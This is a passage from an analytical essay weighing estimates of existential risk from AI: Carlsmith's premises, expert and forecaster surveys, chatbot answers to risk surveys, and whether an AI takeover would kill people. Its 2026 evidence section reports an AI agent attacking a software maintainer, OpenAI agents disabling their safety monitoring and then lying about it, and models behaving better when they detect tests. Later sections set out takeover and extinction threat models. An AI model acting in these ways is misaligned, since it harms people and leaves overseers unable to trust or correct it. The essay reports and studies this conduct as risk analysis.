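| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |
| The last two, if APS systems are feasible | 7% | 90% |

Most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares comes from the last two steps, and much of it is disagreement about what happens after something goes wrong. Carlsmith expects warnings and a reasonable chance of correction. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage yet weak enough to lose, and that governments would respond badly to a warning anyway.

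A good reply to the first of these points is that a newer system with different goals may overtake an AI that waits until it is strong enough to win. Some AIs might therefore attack early and fail, which would alert people to the danger and lead to better defences. This helps only if defences improve faster than the AIs' ability to defeat them.

The risk also depends on the number of attempts and whether their outcomes are independent. If 20 projects each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 33%. If they all used the same safety methods and succeeded or failed together, it would be close to 2%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Even if the world avoided catastrophe until 2070,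 later projects could still cause one. This is a good reason to expect the risk over all time to be higher than the risk by 2070, but it does not show that the estimate for 2070 is too low.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent misbehaviour by AI agents is most relevant to the premises about alignment and damage. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the comparison with faces, because a system can learn what people value without acting on it.

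Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better training may have changed how they would behave in real use, or they may behave better only when they detect a test. Carlsmith's hope that testing will reveal many problems depends on being able to tell these two explanations apart.

In October, ABC News described two cases from OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Weakening oversight is a small example of gaining unintended power, but it is weak evidence of a long-term plan to take control, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

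Progress in automated alignment research suggests a lower probability of misalignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Automated research may therefore help least with problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as a system that hides its goals.

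This misbehaviour should change Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise according to how much more likely it is if the premise is true than if it is false. If it were twice as likely, 40% would become 57%, and the risk once APS systems are feasible and wanted would rise from 10% to 14%. A smaller change seems more reasonable, because people who expect developers to fix problems as they arise would also have expected some misbehaviour by now. The evidence also comes from systems that people could still catch and correct. A far more capable system might recognise every test and hide its goals, so good test results would not show that it was aligned.

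## What surveys and forecasting panels report

Most published estimates of AI risk come from asking people for a number, rather than from multiplying the probabilities of premises as Carlsmith did. The main surveys and panels covered different groups and outcomes. The figures below are each group's median.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
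| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasters who disagreed about AI, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptical) |

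The researchers' 10% is the chance of extinction or lost control at any time, while the panel's 10% is the chance of mass death this century if AI advances quickly, so the matching figures don't mean the two groups agree.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the fourth survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it did not publish the results until September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

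AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording of the main risk question's three versions, one of which is shown to each respondent at random. The general version asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third asks about it happening within 100 years.

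The median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the change since 2023 look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump that far when only a few of them change their minds. 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, so the median would have been below 10% if just over one in a hundred respondents had switched to a lower answer. The mean for the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

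A small change in wording can move the median as much as the year between the surveys did. In 2023, the version about inability to control AI had a median of 10%, while the other two had medians of 5%. The version about control should not have the higher median, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves.

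The 10% of researchers who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at every task. The three versions of the extinction question don't include that assumption, but other researchers may have declined for the same reason.

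If researchers who would put the chance of disaster at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the median for all the researchers invited would fall below 10%. About 34% of them would still answer 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who replied.

The actual bias is probably smaller. The invitation describes the topic as the future of AI progress and does not mention risk. In 2023, about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so worried people being more likely to respond cannot explain the result. Some biases lower the estimate. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risks than average.

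AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues where it recruits participants. This could shift the result in either direction, because those companies employ both some of the most worried researchers and many who are content to build the technology.

In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The others may still take the risk seriously, since someone can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry more about misinformation, which they expect to see every day. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

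### A panel that separates fast and slow progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast catastrophic risk in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its eighth wave had forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end, which would be over 800 million deaths at today's population.

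The panel gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe was:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Neither column matches any of the three scenarios used here. The slow scenario describes only what AI can do in 2030, and people might still build advanced AI in the 70 years after that, so its 2% is not the risk from AI in a world that never builds advanced AI. The 10% is not the risk if AI is misaligned, because people might also kill hundreds of millions with AI that does exactly what they ask.

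The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk estimate. The median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some experts gave high shares because they thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe. They may count a pandemic as AI-related if AI helped design the pathogen, for instance, while others see it mainly as a pandemic. Subtracting 10% from 15% is therefore a poor way to estimate background risk.

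To get an overall risk, we also need the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between 2% and 10%, the total is between

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 4%

and

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 8%

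The panel's forecasts are only a rough guide. The panel was asked to predict what percentage of its own members would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, and a critic objected that the answers are not strictly probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The forecasts also date from 2025, and progress since then has made the rapid scenario more likely.

The 50% chance of a government restriction by 2030, mentioned earlier, also comes from this wave. The panel put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The question covered only safety-based limits on a system's initial public release in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The US government's suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. Some panellists put the risk of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity low, partly because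 they expected warning events to lead governments to protect people before it happened.

### People who already work on the risk

People who have chosen to work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Of those who answered, 59 agreed to make their answers public. The mean was 34%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Half the group put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50% or more.

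The question does not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents disagreed about what "disempowered" meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might still have value. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were left. These two people could give the same number while expecting very different futures.

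The sample also skews toward people who are worried about AI, because those who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. The survey is a good guide to what leaders in AI safety believe, but not to what a neutral group would conclude from the same arguments.

Individual estimates that reach the news are selected even more strongly. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this was Hubinger's personal view, and he considered the risk from current models low. The summary of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036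 to about 2030.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC the same month that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton was commenting on a figure already in the news, so his answer should probably not count as an independent estimate.

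Other people gave higher estimates under different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no deadline, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, his overall three-year estimate would be 35% plus half the risk he expected in that case.

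Irving spoke in a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the series' makers found participants through their own contacts and admit that safety researchers are over-represented. Some warnings contain no number. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

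### Two attempts to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to see whether discussion would change their minds. Hadshar describes its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. After months of argument, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

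The institute then ran a smaller project in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the participants who were concerned about AI risk were all subject experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about 1 point.

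The two groups were much closer on the long run. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing severe harm within the next thousand years, meaning a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. If the yearly risk were constant, the sceptics' 30% would imply about a 2.7% chance of such harm by 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. So they must expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or most of the harm to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or some of both.

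### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from counting different outcomes. If AI takes permanent control but lets everyone live, AI Impacts' question counts that as disempowerment, but the panel's question doesn't count it as a catastrophe. If AI helps someone start a pandemic that kills a billion people, and humanity recovers, only the panel's question counts it.

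"Catastrophe" can also refer to disasters of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in three rounds in late 2025, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual. But its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. The forecasting panel's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

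Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews survey, 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. "Very plausible" could mean anything from a few per cent to near certainty. An AI is also much more likely to pose a major risk to humanity than to destroy it.

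A total can also hide what someone thinks about advanced AI itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance that progress is too slow for anyone to build advanced AI by 2100, a 25% chance that a global prohibition stops it, and a 20% chance that somebody builds it. If the risk of AI-caused catastrophe is 40% when it is built, and negligible otherwise, the total is

0.55 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

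Another forecaster is 90% sure that people will build advanced AI by 2100 and puts the risk at 10% if they do, for a total of 9%. A survey would show the first forecaster as slightly less worried, although they think advanced AI is four times as dangerous. If both learned that a company was about to build it, their estimates of the total risk would rise to 40% and 10%. For this reason, analysts cannot use a total as the conditional risk in a calculation that already includes the probability of building AI.

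A question's deadline also affects the answer. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2120 can estimate almost no risk by 2100 but a high risk over all time.

### Should anyone trust these numbers?

Forecasters' record on AI is mixed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did, and language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

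More recent forecasts seem to have the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the chance were the same each year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance in 2026. One early success doesn't refute the forecast, but it is another error in the same direction.

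AI Impacts' respondents have also given earlier dates in each successive survey. Their median year for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. That optimism should make their dates too early, but so far most surprises have been AI progressing faster than expected.

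This record is a good reason to give more weight to scenarios with rapid progress, which moves the panel's estimate from 2% towards 10%. It is much weaker evidence about whether the 10% is right. Someone who is wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right about whether people will keep control of it, because control depends on alignment methods and governments as well as on progress.

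The more basic objection is that nobody has data on how often advanced AI destroys civilisations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, since "you need to be able to prove or disprove them". A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade fails this test in practice, because humanity's survival would be consistent with the forecast and extinction would leave nobody to check it.

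A single outcome cannot refute any probability other than 0 or 1. A day without rain, for example, doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. We can judge weather forecasters over hundreds of days, but we can judge AI forecasters only on related questions, such as whether a government blocks a model or an AI causes a disaster short of extinction. A poor record on those questions can show that someone understands AI badly, but a good record cannot confirm their extinction estimate.

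AI Impacts accepts that its numbers are rough but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments have to decide whether to speed AI up or restrict it, and either choice rests on a guess about the dangers, whether or not anyone writes it down. These seem like good reasons to run the surveys, but they don't make the answers more accurate.

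The way a question is asked can also greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In one experiment, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Some respondents to ordinary surveys may therefore write 5% when they mean "very unlikely".

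AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. Someone who means one in a million would more likely enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also gave numbers far higher than 5%, and those who had thought most about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. These arguments are good ones for surveys of AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but are weaker for polls of the general public.

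Some experts decline to give a figure. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of AI causing extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it low and the evidence for it very weak. Another group said too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Averaging the numbers would leave this group out and make the field look more confident than it is.

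### When language models answer the survey

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general version of AI Impacts' question in November 2026. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

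The agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk, because the answers are not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes published surveys and arguments about AI risk, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasts. When n estimates have equally large errors and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as

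n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ were 0.5, 241 models would be worth about two. Kauk did not measure this correlation, and it may well be higher.

Two results are harder to explain if the models are simply repeating published figures. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% among the cheapest to 13.2% among the most expensive, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the range the models gave. More capable models may assess the danger better. They may also have absorbed more of the writing on AI risk, or come from companies that train them to take it seriously. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

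The study is more informative about the answers people get from chatbots. These will usually be near 10%, whichever model people use, although human experts disagree far more. Respondents to future surveys may also take their number from a chatbot, which would make their answers less independent than they look.

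## Whether losing control to AI means human extinction

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for human extinction, but in most arguments about AI risk the first step is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. It takes a further argument to show that a takeover would lead to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. A takeover differs from most disasters because the AI would still be there afterwards, able to kill or protect the survivors.

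### Why a misaligned AI might kill people

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives three reasons why an AI that is completely indifferent to people might kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. It might enclose the Sun to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI had no use for anything on it. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and killing them may be easier than guarding against that forever. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described human deaths as a side effect of AIs using the world's resources for their own ends.

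Paul Christiano replied to Soares that a takeover could well kill billions, but mostly for reasons other than those Soares gave. He thinks the most likely cause of extinction is conflict between powerful AIs. A single AI in secure control would lose almost nothing by expanding a few days later, but an AI at war with a rival might lose most of what it could have had by waiting that long, so neither side could risk slowing down to spare people. A weak AI might also kill many people during the takeover because it has to carry out threats or cannot otherwise be sure of winning.

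Industrial expansion could kill people without any conflict. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or strip the Earth for materials. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks such expansion would kill everyone if the AI had all the power and no reason to keep people alive. He also considers AIs whose goals include killing people or altering them beyond recognition, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training, but he thinks such goals are unlikely.

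### What it would cost to spare them

An AI that could expand across the universe would give up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks the AI would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. Christiano similarly estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone.

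A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observes that people spend far more than that on many minor goals, including honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI cared about people even that slightly, it would have a reason to spare them.

A slight preference for sparing people may still not be enough to save them. Greenblatt describes an AI so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Competing AIs may fail to agree on a slower expansion that would suit them all. An AI might also never get round to protecting people if it cares about them so little, much as large organisations neglect small tasks unrelated to their main work. Slight concern also offers little protection during the takeover, when sparing people could make the AI lose.

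### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares says his argument covers only an AI with no concern for people, and he and Christiano disagree about how likely such an AI is. Soares thinks that making an AI care slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, and that a very different mind would probably end up with something people would not recognise as kindness.

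Christiano made his case in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans are the only known highly intelligent species, and he thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans evolved this kindness without anyone trying to produce it, whereas AI developers train their systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. Minds with many messy preferences also have many chances to acquire a little kindness. He could imagine the chance that an AI cares a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

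Soares answered that an AI's concern for humans might take the wrong form. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead use the $5 to help them become creatures that understood friendship. An AI with some interest in humans might likewise replace them with something it liked better, using the few resources it had set aside for them. Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone who turns out to hate the help, they try something else. They can avoid murdering the person without a complete theory of what that person wants.

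Another commenter doubted that human kindness goes as far as Christiano assumes. This commenter loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. Others argued about whether an AI's concern for existing people would last as the AI reflected on its values. One side said that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways that removed that kindness. The other replied that each change could seem right to the AI and the result could still horrify people.

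Christiano's argument against near-certain extinction is the stronger one. The kindness of one species, humans, is weak evidence about AI. But being almost sure that an AI will care less than a billionth as much about people as about everything else requires a strong reason, and "human kindness has complicated causes" is not strong enough. Soares himself was not sure he would put the probability of people ending up dead above 90%, and the exchange made him take more seriously an AI that keeps people alive but warps them. His point about the form an AI's concern for people might take still makes survival less comforting.

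Recent misbehaviour by AI agents does little to settle whether losing control to AI means human extinction. Claude Mythos 5 attacked even when told that its target was a real person, but leaving the target alone meant giving up a way to complete the task, so the result shows at most that any concern for the person was weak. Christiano's argument requires only enough concern for an AI to spare people when doing so means giving up almost nothing.

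Trade could give an indifferent AI a reason to spare people. Humans would have little to offer, and Soares expects that an AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. But if the AI later met aliens who cared about humans, the aliens might offer it something in exchange for humans' survival, or for copies of human brains. Some people also take seriously "acausal" trade, in which parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Soares has called one version of this idea mumbo-jumbo, while Christiano and Greenblatt give such arguments some weight.

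### Putting numbers on deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains how he reached these estimates.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases |
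| AI that wants to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The figure for industrial expansion depends heavily on whether AI cares slightly about people or has some outside reason to spare them. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that it does, but that even then there is a 20% chance the motive is too weak to save people. The chance of a sufficient motive is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%. A commenter on the notes would put the first number at no more than 10–15%, with most of that coming from possible trade with aliens. At 15%, the chance of a sufficient motive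 falls to 12%, and most takeovers would end in mass death unless something else protected people.

Greenblatt counts an AI takeover as causing extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years as a result. People whom the AI rewires to approve of it count as dead if they would consider the change as bad as death, but people who willingly become software do not.

Christiano's 2023 estimates cover other disasters as well as AI takeover. He put the chance of takeover at 22%, with 15% from AI that humans build and 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later. The table compares this with his estimates of mass death and of an irreversibly damaged future, both within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

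| Way the future goes wrong | Chance | Chance that it kills most people |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| Other irreversible damage, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | 0% |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

On these figures, half of all takeovers kill most people, and more than half of the irreversibly damaged futures leave most people alive. "Most" means more than 50%, so the chance of extinction after a takeover must be lower than one half. Christiano said his answers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

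By 2026 Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September, expected a takeover much sooner. In lectures that November, reprinted in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said the risk of takeover within three years was high. He put it at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hoped the real figure would be much lower because they would take more care. On a podcast the same month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026).

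The coin flip does not by itself show greater pessimism, because in 2023 Christiano had also given about a 50% chance of takeover if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it, compared with 22% under realistic policies. The timing has changed more. His warnings about deaths remain close to his earlier view. He wrote in September that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*. In the lectures he called it "reasonably likely" that many would die during the transition or soon after it.

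### From a takeover estimate to an extinction estimate

Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% in 2026 and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying the two estimates gives

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

The 9% is the chance that AI takes over within the next ten years (35%) and that humanity dies out as a result within 300 years of the takeover (25%). It shouldn't be reported as the chance of extinction within ten years, because the ten-year limit applies only to the takeover.

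The chance of extinction within the decade is lower than 9%. Greenblatt says he expects most deaths within a few years of a takeover but that full extinction could take considerably longer. If takeover is equally likely in each of the ten years and any extinction comes five years later, only takeovers in the first half of the decade would cause extinction before the decade ends, and the chance would be about 4%. If extinction took 20 years, the chance would be zero. The 9% also leaves out takeovers after the decade, so it is too low as an estimate of extinction from takeover at any time. A further 15% chance of these later takeovers would add nearly 4 percentage points.

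Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. If all of that risk came from AI takeover, and Greenblatt were right that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, Hubinger would have to put the chance of takeover above 40%, and higher still if some takeovers caused extinction only after the decade ended. He may instead think that a takeover is more likely to cause extinction than Greenblatt does.

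For people alive today, their own chance of dying matters more than the chance that everyone dies. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 50% gives an average person about a 17.5% chance of being killed as a result of a takeover in the next ten years, roughly twice the figure for extinction.

### Survival and catastrophe

Greenblatt's 25% for extinction and Carlsmith's 95% for existential catastrophe once AI has disempowered humanity could both be right, because a future can be an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Suppose that AI keeps everyone alive in comfort on a billionth of the resources within reach and does nothing worthwhile with the rest. If value grows in proportion to resources, that future is worth about a billionth of the best feasible one, and humanity's survival adds very little. If what matters most is that people now alive are not killed and that humanity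 continues, the same future is far better than extinction, even though people have permanently lost control of it.

This difference in values shapes the dispute over how to describe the danger. Soares cares mainly about what becomes of the wider universe, so he has spent little time on whether some people might survive. One critic replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so nobody should tell them that death is almost certain unless the evidence supports it. That seems right, and reassurance requires the same care, because a 75% chance that some humans survive does not mean a 75% chance of an acceptable future.

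Extinction also need not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors follow. Greenblatt's estimate excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or become very different beings, but it includes cases where an AI kills everyone and then builds a flourishing civilisation. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano sketched a case for accepting AI successors, which he thought closer to the views of the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. The argument is that earlier generations might have disliked later changes in human values, yet people today benefit from them, and that a civilisation of AIs need not be as barren as the usual example of a universe full of paperclips. Someone who accepts this could think the killing terribly wrong and still value the future well above zero.

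## How the value of a misaligned outcome depends on the AI's design

A misaligned AI in permanent control could fill a galaxy with paperclips, fill it with happy minds, or leave it empty. Humans lose control in each case, but the futures differ enormously in value. On the scale where 0 is a lifeless universe and 1 is the best feasible future, a rough formula for that value is

V = s₁c₁q₁ + s₂c₂q₂ + …

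with one term for each use of resources. Here s is the share of resources that goes to the use, c is the chance that it involves conscious beings, and q is how much good it does per unit of resources if it does, compared with the best possible use. The formula assumes that only conscious experience matters and that value grows in proportion to resources, which some moral theories deny.

Suppose one AI uses all its resources on factories. The numbers here are invented. The minds running the factories have a 50% chance of being conscious, and if they are, their lives are worth 1% of the best use of the same resources. V is then 0.005. Another AI uses 5% of its resources to create minds with good lives and wastes the rest. These minds have a 90% chance of being conscious, and if they are, their lives are worth half of the best use of the same resources. V is then 0.0225, more than four times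 as much.

### One simple goal

The usual example of a misaligned AI is one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips feel nothing, so any value must come from the AI or from the workers it builds. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues in a 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that such an AI might enjoy making paperclips. The goal seems arbitrary, but so does a person's desire for a luxury watch, and Barnett sees no reason to count the person's satisfaction and ignore the AI's.

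Whether the AI would enjoy anything depends partly on what intelligence is. Many people who worry about AI see intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and see joy, curiosity and friendship as things that humans happen to want. On that view, an AI could be extremely intelligent without having any of them. But if consciousness comes with any sufficiently complex mind, as Barnett suspects, it may be hard to build an advanced AI that isn't conscious.

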